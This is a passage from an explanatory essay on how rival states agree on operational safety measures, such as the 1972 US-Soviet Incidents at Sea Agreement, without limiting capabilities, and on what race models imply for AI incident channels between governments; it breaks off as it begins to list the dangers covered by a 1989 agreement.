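# How Rival States Cooperate on Operational Safety While Competing on Capability

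## Safety measures and capability limits: the distinction

Rival states sometimes agree on ways to prevent accidents between their forces without limiting the weapons each can build. Such agreements are a modest part of arms control, the wider practice of military cooperation between potential enemies. Treaties that cap or ban weapons are the better-known part. The United States and the Soviet Union signed examples of both on consecutive days at the Moscow summit of May 1972, which makes the two kinds easy to compare.

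On May 25 John Warner, the US Secretary of the Navy, and the Soviet admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas, known as INCSEA. It set rules for how the two navies' ships and aircraft should behave when they came close to one another. On May 26 the two governments signed two accords on long-range nuclear missiles and the defenses against them. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* in the State Department's published record, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty confined each side's missile defenses to two areas, and the Interim Agreement limited the overall level of offensive missile forces. The Interim Agreement, better known as SALT I, did not require either side to reduce its forces, according to the Wilson Center's account of the summit.

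Moss, a specialist on the Nixon recordings at the U.S. Naval War College, writes in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute that the missile accords overshadowed the naval agreement. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, listed it among seven bilateral agreements in his *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1972). He told Nixon that, commercial matters aside, Nixon would probably not want to spend much time on any of them with the Soviet leaders. In his memoirs, Kissinger called such accords "not politically significant."

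An operational safety measure is an agreed rule, notice or shared technique meant to make accidents less likely without limiting what either side may build or own. A capability limit is an agreement that caps or bans weapons, technology or their development. INCSEA is an operational safety measure. According to the standard summary, published by the Federation of American Scientists, it "does not directly affect the size, weaponry, or force structure of the parties." Either navy could have doubled its number of destroyers the following year without breaching it. The ABM Treaty was a capability limit, so a third ring of ABM launchers would have breached it however safely the crews ran them.

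### What can go wrong, and what rivals can do about it

The word "accident" often covers three different dangers. An accident proper is an event nobody intended, such as a collision between two ships. In unauthorized use, somebody deliberately fires a weapon without the authority to do so. Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict starts or grows because one side mistakes an accident or a routine act for a deliberate attack. These dangers need different remedies. Good seamanship helps prevent collisions, but preventing unauthorized use takes other measures, such as locks on warheads.

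Inadvertent escalation is the least intuitive of these because it can happen even when everyone involved has followed orders. Moss traces it to the standing rules of engagement for US forces, which oblige a ship's commander to defend the ship against demonstrated hostile intent as well as hostile acts. In April 2016, two Russian Su-24 attack aircraft made several low passes over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. A captain in that position has to judge very quickly whether a jet at deck level is showing off or attacking, and a wrong guess could mean losing the ship or shooting down a pilot who had no intention of attacking.

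The encyclopedia entry *Arms Control and Arms Race* separates steps that make accidents and unauthorized uses of force less likely from steps that make them less likely to lead to war. The measures that rivals have tried or debated fall into four kinds. Rules of conduct are agreed standards for how forces behave when they meet, as under INCSEA. Notification means telling the other side, in advance or promptly afterwards, about an event it might misread, such as a missile test. Transfer of safety know-how means giving a rival a technique that makes its weapons or systems less prone to accident or misuse. Rules for a shared environment protect a place both sides use, such as Earth's orbits, from damage either could do to it.

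Know-how is different because a state can't always hand it over on paper. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and can't fully write down. A rival might need the state's engineers to be there in person, and those engineers would also learn from the rival.

Safety measures partly overlap with what diplomats call confidence-building measures, an older term for steps that make one side's military activity more predictable to the other. Notification is the clearest example, and the standard summary of INCSEA also classes that agreement as a confidence-building measure. Some safety measures fall outside this category, such as a coded lock on a rival's warhead, which makes the warhead harder to use if stolen but doesn't make the rival's behavior more predictable. Some confidence-building measures, such as short-notice inspections, mainly make a surprise attack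 harder and have little to do with accidents.

### Where the idea came from

In 1960, it wasn't obvious that enemies could cooperate on military matters without disarming. *Heroes of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019), by the arms control historian Michael Krepon, recounts that the Eisenhower administration's talks on ending nuclear tests and preventing surprise attack had failed. Moscow and Washington were each proposing complete disarmament, with the steps ordered so that the other would refuse. That summer, scholars met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, to look for a more practical approach. Two of them, the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, brought the results together in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961).

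Their argument starts from the observation that two armed enemies share some interests. Both lose in a war that neither wants, both pay for the arms competition, and both would prefer any war that did come to be smaller, so the two sides have something to bargain over. Krepon notes that the joint efforts they recommended included avoiding false alarms. Schelling made the same point about shared interests in game-theoretic terms in *The Future of Arms Control*, an article of the same year. He described military preparations, and even war, as nonzero-sum, meaning that one side's gain need not equal the other's loss.

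The theory did not require fewer weapons, which is striking given how people now use the term "arms control." Eric Edelman's 2021 paper on the history of arms control for CSBA, a Washington think tank, quotes the passage in which Schelling and Halperin leave open whether the most promising measures would reduce some forces, increase others or only change how states deploy them. Their definition covered "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that lower the likelihood of war, its violence or the cost of being ready for it. Perkovich still begins from those words in *No Losers*, more than sixty years later. INCSEA and the ABM Treaty are both arms control under that definition, so distinguishing them requires another term.

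Paul Davis of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the US military, distinguished two kinds of arms control when writing about the armies facing each other in Germany. *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Operational Arms Control in Europe's Central Region* (Davis, 1988) defines operational arms control as regulation that affects the operations and readiness of forces, including how they train and exercise and where they are stationed. Structural arms control limits the size and composition of forces. This distinction is similar to the one between safety measures and capability limits, but not identical.

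Operational safety measures are not quite the same as the operational measures Davis proposed. He complained that earlier work on operational measures had concentrated on confidence-building and the avoidance of accidental war, and he wanted them to do more. To make an invasion of West Germany harder, he proposed ceilings on ammunition and bridging equipment in forward areas, and on the number of divisions that either alliance could hold at high readiness. Such rules govern how an army operates, but they are also meant to weaken the attacker. Operational safety measures are the narrower group of rules that exist to prevent accidents. They also include the transfer of know-how, which falls outside Davis's category because it regulates nobody's forces.

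Davis worried that Moscow might use operational agreements to improve the political atmosphere and attract Western investment while leaving in place the imbalance in numbers that mainly threatened NATO. His worry also applies to the narrower group of safety agreements, which can reduce the pressure on governments to limit capabilities. The 1972 summit doesn't support this worry, since the two sides signed both kinds of agreement in the same week, but one summit is not much evidence either way.

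The best-known general objection to arms control came from the strategist Colin Gray, and Edelman restates it with some sympathy. Gray held that the states most in need of arms control are the least able to agree on it, because the quarrel that makes them arm also stops them from signing. Schelling and Halperin had already answered part of this objection. They argued that weapons feed conflicts as well as reflect them, because the size and character of each side's forces shape what the other side fears. Gray's objection seems to apply more strongly to capability limits than to safety measures, since two rival navies can agree on ways to avoid collisions without settling the quarrel that made them arm. The quarrel still matters, because it determines whether a near miss embarrasses the captain or serves as a useful threat.

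Edelman reaches a similar conclusion. He thinks the Cold War treaties did little to stabilize the arms race, but he finds a more compelling case that they improved crisis stability, meaning they reduced leaders' incentive to strike first in a crisis. His evidence is that the crises of 1973 and 1983 ended without nuclear war. This evidence is weak, because they might have ended the same way without any agreements.

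### Three cases near the line

An operational safety measure is one that is meant to prevent accidents and does not limit what either side may build or own. Some measures meet one of these conditions much better than the other.

During the INCSEA talks, the Soviet side asked for precise limits on how close ships and aircraft could come to each other, while the American side wanted general wording about prudence and caution, according to a briefing paper summarized in an editorial note to Kissinger's memorandum. The Soviets gave way, with a promise that the two sides could return to the matter. *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (Raynova, 2016) sets out the resulting text, which requires surveillance ships to "stay at a distance which avoids the risk of collision."

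A fixed minimum distance would not have reduced either side's fleet, but in 1972 a ship often had to be close to another to see what it was doing. A hundred-yard limit would have barely hindered a surveillance vessel, whereas a thirty-mile limit would have put the aircraft carrier it was following over the horizon. As the required distance increases, a collision rule gradually becomes a limit on intelligence-gathering, with no natural point at which the change happens. This may not be why the Americans refused a fixed distance. Moss reports only that the US Navy wanted conduct to follow the International Rules of the Road. The effect of a given distance also changes with technology. A thirty-mile limit would restrict surveillance less today because, as Moss observes, ships and aircraft no longer need to be near each other to keep watch. He suggests that fixed distances for aircraft may now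 make sense.

Locks can also increase a rival's capability. A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock meant to prevent the unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Helping a rival fit PALs easily meets the definition of a safety measure, because neither state has to give up any warheads. But a government that fears a rogue officer has reason to keep its warheads in a guarded depot, and once it trusts its locks, it may send more warheads to units in the field. This is called risk compensation, which means taking more risks because a safety measure has made each one smaller. Suppose the locks halve the chance of misuse for each deployed weapon and the rival then deploys twice as many. The expected number of misuses stays the same, and the rival has a more usable force. If the rival deploys only a few more weapons with the same locks, both sides are safer.

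Among safety measures, a ban on one kind of test comes closest to being a capability limit. A ban on tests in which a missile smashes a satellite to pieces may be meant purely for safety, since the fragments endanger everyone's satellites. Yet testing is part of developing a weapon, and a state that cannot test has less reason to trust that its weapon will work, so the ban meets the definition of a capability limit. How much it limits capability depends on which tests it still allows. A state that may still fly the missile past an empty point in space loses some confidence but keeps the weapon. A ban on all tests would be far more restrictive and would clearly be more than a safety measure. *How to control?*, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's course chapter on the forms of arms control, presents the US and Russian moratoria on nuclear testing as plain examples of arms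 control. Even a narrow ban affects states unequally, because a state that has finished its tests gives up less than one that has yet to start.

The line is a matter of degree. Davis acknowledged "a realm of ambiguity" in his own distinction, since a limit on the ratio of active to reserve forces, for example, could count as operational or structural. As a workable test, a measure is about safety if complying takes little from a state apart from the freedom to be reckless, as under INCSEA, and it is a capability limit if the restraint is itself the point, as with the ABM Treaty. Cases in between have to be argued individually, based on the particular number, the weapon and what each side can do without it.

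### Artificial intelligence

Governments now face a version of the same choice over AI. Limits on the capabilities of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are difficult because capabilities are intangible. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium makes this point about autonomous functions in weapons, which inspectors cannot count as they count launchers. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, though governments have not agreed on a precise definition. An AI incident channel, a standing line between governments for warnings and questions about such events, avoids the problem of counting capabilities because it does not restrict either side's models.

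There is some evidence that modest agreements last. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the United States and Russia have no arms control between them for the first time since 1972. They must mean capability limits, because they go on to call the two countries' launch-notice agreements durable and successful, and those agreements would count as arms control under Schelling and Halperin's definition. But an agreement may last because it requires very little, so durability is limited evidence that it works. Two questions remain. When have rival states managed to agree on operational safety measures, when have they failed, and what did the measures achieve? And do the measures that governments are now taking against AI incidents, including the US-Chinese steps of 2026, fit the same pattern?

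## Why a state might want its rival to be safer, and why it might not

A government that helps a rival avoid accidents is doing an enemy a favor, so it needs a reason. The usual reasoning has four premises:

1. The rival's accident could harm the state that offers the help.
2. The measure makes that accident less likely.
3. The measure does not shift the balance of power.
4. Each side gains from complying anyway, or can see whether the other complies.

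Each of these can fail, and a measure may satisfy all four between one pair of rivals but not between another. The theoretical work most undermines the claim that a safety measure makes accidents less likely, even though that claim looks true by definition.

### Accidents that cross the border

Most military accidents hurt the side that has them, so a state may have no reason to want its rival to be safer, and may even benefit from the rival's accidents. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft on races for dangerous technologies, mentions the US military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets around the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. Germany and Japan had no reason to want fewer of these deaths, because losing pilots in training made the United States a weaker enemy.

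But some accidents harm other countries. During the Cold War, American and Soviet early-warning systems several times reported attacks that weren't happening, and a false alarm in one country could have led it to attack the other. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives biological examples. Anthrax escaped from a Soviet weapons laboratory and killed people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and genetic evidence suggests that the influenza epidemic of 1977–78 also started in a laboratory. The paper presents both as harms to outsiders, but the influenza is a much better example because it spread between countries, while the anthrax stayed in one city.

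The premise therefore holds for a narrow class of accidents, such as collisions between the two sides' forces and false alarms that look like attacks. It also requires each side to fear the shared disaster more than losing to the other. Stafford and colleagues assume this in their model. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow hostility as high as the point where a state is indifferent between a disaster and its rival's victory. A state that hostile has no interest in its rival's safety for its own sake.

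### When safer means more

The standard objection to the second premise comes from research on cars. Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, argued that safety rules made accidents less harmful to drivers, who responded by taking more risks. Peltzman told Strong in *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* that he had asked a research assistant to estimate what the death rate would have been without the regulation. The assistant compared that estimate with the actual rate and found no benefit.

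Risk compensation could cancel the benefit of a rule at sea, just as it could with warhead locks. Suppose two navies have 100 close encounters a year, each with a 1 in 5,000 chance of disaster, so the yearly risk is about 2%. A new rule of conduct halves the danger of each encounter to 1 in 10,000, which cuts the yearly risk to about 1%. If captains and their admirals then worry less and send ships in close twice as often, there are 200 encounters a year and the risk returns to about 2%.

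The navy that doubled its encounters has gained more surveillance of its rival, while the rival has gained nothing and faces the same danger as before. Peltzman described drivers who harmed others in a similar way. According to Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, Peltzman concluded that additional deaths among people outside the cars offset the effect of regulation on the people inside them.

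Later research supports a weaker version of Peltzman's claim. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found that drivers took some additional risks, but the direct protection from the safety devices appeared to far outweigh the effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, used data on seat belt use from every US jurisdiction. They found that belts reduced total traffic deaths, although by much less than the federal safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for the idea that belted drivers compensate by taking more risks. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) note that most tests have found some offsetting behavior, but that those tests relied on aggregate data, which can't show how individual drivers responded.

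For cars, riskier driving probably offsets part of the benefit of safety measures, but rarely all of it. States may not behave like drivers. How often a navy encounters its rival depends on its missions and its number of ships, and fear of a collision may have little effect on either. A safety measure encourages risk-taking only if the danger was holding someone back. Some feared this was true of Soviet nuclear alerts, and warned that better locks on the weapons would encourage riskier ones.

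### A model in which safety backfires

Stafford and colleagues use a model of a race between two states to work out when this happens. Each state has a level of technical knowledge, from one to three, and may move up a level after each round. In every round it can wait or deploy a version of the technology. Deploying a more capable version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them. Once a state reaches the third level, its technology is safe. A state's payoff is 0 if it wins, −1 if there is a disaster, and −e if it loses, where e is a number between 0 and 1 that they call enmity.

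In one example, enmity is a mild 0.3 and one state starts a step ahead. The result depends on the chance of disaster each time a state deploys the most capable version it can build. If that chance is below about 17%, both states always deploy their most capable version. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind can reasonably hold off. Above about 20%, one possible outcome is that both hold off, and if the state that is behind catches up, both deploy only a weaker version that they understand better.

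Now suppose that engineers reduce the danger per use from 21% to 16%. In the model, the total chance of disaster over the whole race rises from about 4% to about 17%. Further improvements reduce the total, but even at 5% per use it remains slightly above 5%, because both states are still deploying everything they have. The total was lower at 21% because fear of the technology made both states cautious.

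The result reverses as enmity rises. Bitter rivals deploy dangerous technology even when it is very dangerous, so a safety improvement does less to erode their caution and is more likely to reduce the total risk. Help with safety is therefore most likely to work where political support for it is weakest, and most likely to backfire between rivals who are only moderately hostile. Lower enmity never raises the risk in the model, so this is not an argument for hostility.

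Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their safety work until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially, or work on the safety of a less potent version of the technology so that states choose it instead.

These conclusions depend on the assumptions that states know each other's level of knowledge and that progress arrives at a fixed rate. The analysis also selects the safest of the possible outcomes, so real rivals could do worse. The main results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it or when there are more than two states, and they largely hold when even the highest level of knowledge is not safe.

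*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a newer paper, suggests that the kind of safety improvement also matters. In its model, two firms choose how fast to advance while a safety threshold rises at a steady pace. Once the leading firm passes the threshold, both firms face a chance of disaster that grows with the size of the overshoot. The firms race when this chance is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium and the leader pauses to let the threshold catch up. Making a given overshoot less dangerous therefore encourages racing, much as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Making the threshold rise faster discourages racing, because a firm can grow quickly while staying within the threshold. The model is about profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

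Taken together, the models imply that whether the second premise holds depends on the rival. If the rival holds back because it fears an accident, a partial safety improvement may do harm, but if it is already taking the risk, the improvement is almost entirely beneficial.

### What the rival learns along the way

The third premise is that the measure does not change the balance of power. The objection is that safety and usefulness are hard to separate, since a weapon its owner can trust is a better weapon. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) supports making competitors safer for the sake of America's own safety, but warns that helping make Chinese AI safer could also advance China's capabilities, a problem with AI safety research generally. It therefore recommends avoiding technical cooperation and concentrating on risk-management procedures and incident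 reporting.

This is a sensible way to protect the balance, but it gives up the measures that might reduce the danger most. A state could also accept some shift in the balance in exchange for its rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022, also a preliminary draft) analyzes a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous ones. Its precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that gave up nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

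Money works less well than shared knowledge. A laggard that takes a lump sum can go on racing. If the leader pays in installments, it will stop paying once it is too far ahead for the laggard to threaten to catch up, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough for its threat to remain credible, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. But the bargain works only for certain gaps between the two. When the rewards for being first are high, the gap sometimes has to be neither too small nor too large. The bargain also limits capability and improves safety as a result, so it shows that a shift in the balance can be worthwhile. It does not show that safety measures avoid such a shift.

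Helping the more careful competitor does not reliably improve safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) presents a model in which subsidizing a developer who is much more safety-conscious than the others often improves safety, but subsidizing one who is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm.

### Seeing enough without exposing too much

In the first of the fourth premise's two routes, complying is in each side's interest whatever the other does. An agreement can still help, because a state may want to be safer but not know how, and its rival may have the know-how it lacks. Or each side may be happy to follow any reasonable rule as long as both follow the same one. Two ships approaching head-on both want to avoid a collision, but each needs to know which way the other will turn.

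When a state could gain by breaking a rule, its rival has to be able to detect the violation. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this need for monitoring is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. An inspector who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where the gates are and how many troops guard it. Monitoring has to reveal enough to assure one side that the other is complying, which they call the transparency requirement. But it must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would do better to use the information in an attack or an arms race, which they call the security requirement. No agreement is possible if the inspectors need more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

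Their formal condition for the transparency requirement shows why safety measures often get off lightly. Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, a state will refrain from secretly arming if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the value of the deal the cheater stands to lose, G is what it would gain from having the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected punishment and the right side is the temptation.

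With invented values of λ = 0.1, S = 20 and k = 1, a weapon worth 50 to the cheater creates a temptation of 4, and the other side has to detect about one attempt in nine. If the weapon is worth 150, the temptation is 14, and the other side has to detect two attempts in three, which may require inspectors on the ground. If it is worth only 10, the temptation is zero, and the deal holds without monitoring. A captain who breaks a rule about safe distances usually gains little that lasts, so the temptation to break such rules is usually low.

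Coe and Vaynman's cases show that the problem is real when the gains are large. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programs. But he slept in the palaces, the office also ran his bodyguard, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. He obstructed the inspections even though he had suspended the programs by 1996. Between the world wars, Britain refused inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few stocks it had, making its guarantee to France less convincing.

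Agreements succeeded where states could check compliance from outside. The interwar naval treaties limited large warships, which take years to build in open shipyards where spies and newspapers can see them. SALT I became possible once states could count missile silos by satellite. The 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles required inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to make them less revealing. A sensor at a missile factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

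Most operational safety measures avoid the trade-off between verification and secrecy, though for different reasons. Navies can check compliance with rules of conduct at sea without opening a base to anyone, because the other navy is present whenever a ship breaks them. Countries can check compliance with rules against creating debris in orbit by tracking the fragments. Notice of a missile launch is fairly easy to check, because a rival with early-warning satellites will see a launch that nobody announced. Checking that a rival has fitted locks on its warheads, by contrast, would mean looking inside its weapons, which is about as sensitive as an inspection can get. But no check is necessary if the rival wants to keep its weapons out of the wrong hands.

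AI incidents are easier to hide, so outsiders may never learn of one that a government keeps quiet. An honest report may also reveal a weakness that the rival can exploit. RAND's preferred measure avoids handing over technology, but it still faces the difficulty Coe and Vaynman describe.

### When knowing more makes the race more dangerous

Monitoring and reporting can also change how hard the two sides compete, even if neither would use the information to attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues model two states racing to build a dangerous technology. Each has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. The state with better performance is more likely to win, and the winner's safety level is the probability that the technology works without causing a disaster.

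The decisiveness of a race is how much a small lead in performance helps a state win. At a decisiveness of 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a state barely better than even odds of winning. At 6, the same lead gives it about a 65% chance. Higher decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because states gain more by cutting corners on safety.

Safety in the model also depends on whether the states know each other's capabilities. If capabilities are public, the states may discover that they are far apart, which leaves little reason to cut corners, or that they are close, so that cutting corners could decide the race. In indecisive races, the reassurance from a wide gap matters more, and public information is safer than private information. In highly decisive races between hostile states, the temptation created by a narrow gap can matter more, making private information safer. In the paper's example,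 the switch comes at a decisiveness of about 6. In the extreme case where the better performer always wins, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 produces a safety level of 0.5, and a tie produces a safety level of zero.

A tie can thus be the worst situation in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, whereas Stafford and colleagues find that it can be safer than a gap. Stafford and colleagues worry about a laggard that is capable enough to win by gambling and hostile enough to try, and in their model such a laggard becomes more careful when it catches up. The results differ because Emery-Xu and colleagues treat safety only as something that reduces performance, and winning depends on the difference between the two states. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues assume that catching up gives a state knowledge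 that lets it achieve the same performance more safely, and that a rival's position doesn't reduce the chance that a deployment succeeds. Which model fits better depends on whether knowing more about a technology makes it safer to use.

Direct evidence is limited. Participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) were more inclined to choose the unsafe option when they were behind, which supports the worry about laggards, but they were playing a simplified game with no national stakes. Emery-Xu and colleagues offer historical illustrations, including the missile race of the late 1950s, when Khrushchev boasted of Soviet missile production and the US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States built quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviets' 4. This shows secrecy intensifying a race, but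 that race was mostly about the number of missiles, while their model is about how carefully states build something new.

The value of information also depends on whether rivals can respond to what they learn. The states in the Emery-Xu model choose once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward restraint. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other, and secrecy makes their restraint harder to sustain because a firm that hides its progress can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Safety agreements between states look more like the second case, since the two sides meet again and can retaliate.

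The effect of sharing information also depends on what is shared. A launch notice gives the rival a time and place but very little about who is ahead, so it should reduce false alarms without making the race tighter. A detailed account of an AI incident could reveal how capable the system was, which in a close race is the information most likely to make the rival hurry.

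## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement

INCSEA is a good case for checking these arguments against events because the two navies kept competing after they signed it, and either could have broken it in the more than fifty years since.

### Trouble at sea

In the 1950s the dangerous encounters were mostly in the air. American aircraft flew along the Soviet border, and sometimes across it, to locate Soviet radars, and Soviet forces tried to shoot them down. More than a hundred airmen died, according to McKinney's (2019) review of the book *Incidents at Sea* by David Winkler, a former US Navy officer and the leading historian of the agreement. In July 1953 American fighters shot down a Soviet passenger plane. The American flights became less frequent after 1960, when satellites could do some of their work.

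In July 1960 the American submarine *George Washington* fired a ballistic missile from under water. This changed the minds of Soviet strategists, who had believed that nuclear weapons made navies irrelevant. The Soviet Union first sent unarmed spy ships disguised as trawlers, which harassed American carriers and occasionally collided with American vessels. Without guns, these ships could not escalate very far, but in the second half of the decade Soviet warships joined the harassment.

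Chai (2003), a Taiwanese naval officer, lists the usual kinds of incident in *Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait*. The list, like much of the study, comes from Sean Lynn-Jones's 1985 article "A Quiet Success for Arms Control." Ships maneuvered so that the other side had to turn away or be hit, often while a carrier was launching aircraft or a ship was refueling. Aircraft made low passes over ships. Crews pointed guns, missile launchers and fire-control radars at each other in mock attacks, shone searchlights onto each other's bridges and fired flares. Live fire in exercises endangered ships that had come close to watch. Some of this was meant to gather intelligence and some to send a political message. Chai adds that navies traditionally give captains, especially submarine captains, wide freedom to act without asking first.

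Histories of the agreement usually mention two incidents. In 1967, Soviet warships collided with the destroyer USS *Walker* as it tried to stop them from disrupting flight operations on the carrier USS *Hornet* in the Sea of Japan. On May 25, 1968, four years to the day before the signing, a Soviet Tu-16 bomber made several close passes of the carrier USS *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea and crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, treats the crash as part of the groundwork for the talks. But the United States had already proposed them in March 1968, according to the Federation of American Scientists' chronology. The crash may have helped persuade Moscow, but the Soviet government did not accept until November 1970.

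### What each side wanted

Navies have far fewer ships than armies have tanks, so each ship lost in a collision matters. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a minor collision to become a crisis.

McKinney reports that the Soviet Navy welcomed the talks, apparently because its leaders feared that young, inexperienced officers might rashly set off a showdown between the superpowers. This motive is uncertain because Winkler interviewed or wrote to almost every important American participant but used almost no Russian sources. If the report is right, Moscow valued the agreement partly as a way to discipline its own captains, and a state with that aim has little reason to cheat.

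The agreement also raised the Soviet Navy's standing. Russia had always been a land power, and its navy ranked below its army. Pedrozo points out that INCSEA gave the navy a relationship with its American counterpart that the Red Army did not have. In *Trust Began with a Lie*, Winkler quotes Captain Edward Melanson, who sat on several US delegations, as saying that the Americans saw a technical agreement, while the Soviet Navy saw one that "set their service apart from the rest." Pedrozo later gave this prestige as one reason not to sign a similar agreement with China, and the United States never has.

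American officials, for their part, wanted to avoid giving away too much. In February 1971 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971) ordered a study of the coming talks that would examine "the military and intelligence factors involved." John Warner, then Under Secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow that October. He returned with an understanding, subject to both governments' approval, that met all the major US objectives, partly because the Soviets agreed to postpone the questions he had no authority to discuss, mostly about aircraft flying near other aircraft.

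The Soviets expected something in return at a second round. Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the council's staff thought a formal agreement was probably in the American interest. In Sonnenfeldt (1971), *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, he asked for a further study to make sure that the US position "would adequately protect our operational and intelligence interests." A week later, Kissinger (1971), *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, ordered that study, due December 8. It was to cover American aircraft near Soviet aircraft and ships, and consider whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments. The second round, in Washington in May 1972, days before the Moscow summit, produced an agreement between governments. The final text includes a rule on approaching the other side's aircraft, so the Soviets got at least part of what they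 asked for.

### The rules

The agreement's second article required captains to follow the letter and spirit of the international rules for preventing collisions. The modern version of those rules was still being negotiated and did not take effect until July 1977. Most of the agreement's other rules address particular kinds of harassment from the 1960s.

| Practice in the 1960s | Rule in the agreement |
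|---|---|
| Forcing the other side's ships to turn away | Stay well clear. Do not hinder the other side's formations, or ships that are launching aircraft or refueling. |
| Shadowing a ship at close range | Keep far enough away to avoid a collision. Do not embarrass or endanger the ship under surveillance. |
| Low passes by aircraft | Approach ships and aircraft with the greatest caution. No aerobatics over ships and no dropping of hazardous objects near them. |
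| Mock attacks | None, by ships or by aircraft. |
| Searchlights and flares | Do not light up the other ship's bridge or launch anything toward a passing ship. |
| Live fire near other vessels | Warn mariners and airmen, as a rule three to five days ahead. |

Formations also had to keep their maneuvers out of heavy shipping traffic. Ships within sight of each other had to use recognized signals, and ships exercising with a submerged submarine had to signal the submarine's presence.

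Some of these rules leave more room for argument than others. A photograph can show whether a ship shone a searchlight on another ship's bridge, but whether a pilot used "the greatest caution" is a matter of opinion.

Disputes went first to the naval attachés in the two capitals, then to an annual review. According to Chai, the complaining navy sent its report well before the review so that the other could investigate. Both sides arrived with a fixed agenda and evidence such as photographs, videotapes, charts and navigation logs. When the evidence showed that one side was at fault, that side usually admitted it and took action. The meetings were private, so neither side was arguing for a public audience. Because INCSEA was not a treaty, the US Senate never debated it.

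The delegates were sailors and naval aviators. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) partly credits the agreement's success to its being run by naval officers instead of diplomats, since some of those officers might have to apply the rules at sea. McKinney reports that Winkler, too, considers the attaché channel and the annual review essential to the agreement's survival.

### What the agreement left out

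The largest omission was the fixed minimum distance that the Soviets had asked for. Two of the 1971 memos name intelligence-gathering as an interest to protect, which makes it more likely that this was part of the reason the Americans refused, but neither memo mentions distances. The disagreement continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Moss's U.S. Naval Institute article quotes Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet, complaining in 2016 that the agreement specified neither "the distance of approach, nor the distance of departure."

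A fixed distance is easy to check and leaves a nervous captain less to interpret. But a pilot can fly dangerously while staying just outside the limit, and a distance that suits a calm day in the open ocean may be wrong in a crowded strait. Chai thinks general wording suits navies with long experience of meeting foreign ships, and that Taiwan and China, whose navies lacked that experience, might need fixed distances in sensitive waters.

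The agreement also had no rules to keep submerged submarines clear of other vessels, beyond the signals that surface ships had to show. In March 1984 the *Washington Post* reported that a Soviet submarine had bumped into an American carrier. The rules applied only on and over the high seas, not in the territorial waters that each state claims.

### The 1973 Protocol and the 1989 agreement

The first annual review opened in Washington in May 1973, with Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel leading the American side. He told his delegation not to posture or look for secrets, and to remember that "we both see the foolishness of the games of chicken." The Soviet delegation's luggage had missed its connection in New York, and when Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev asked where it was, Weinel joked that the Americans hadn't finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel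 was. On May 22 the two sides filled a gap in the agreement by signing a Protocol in which each promised not to make mock attacks on the other's nonmilitary ships.

The other extension took much longer. On June 12, 1989, the chiefs of the two countries' armed forces signed an agreement on dangerous military activities, which took effect in January 1990. It covered soldiers, ground vehicles, ships and aircraft, and so reached beyond the high seas. The text, in the United Nations' *Agreement on the prevention of dangerous military activities* (1990), deals with four dangers:

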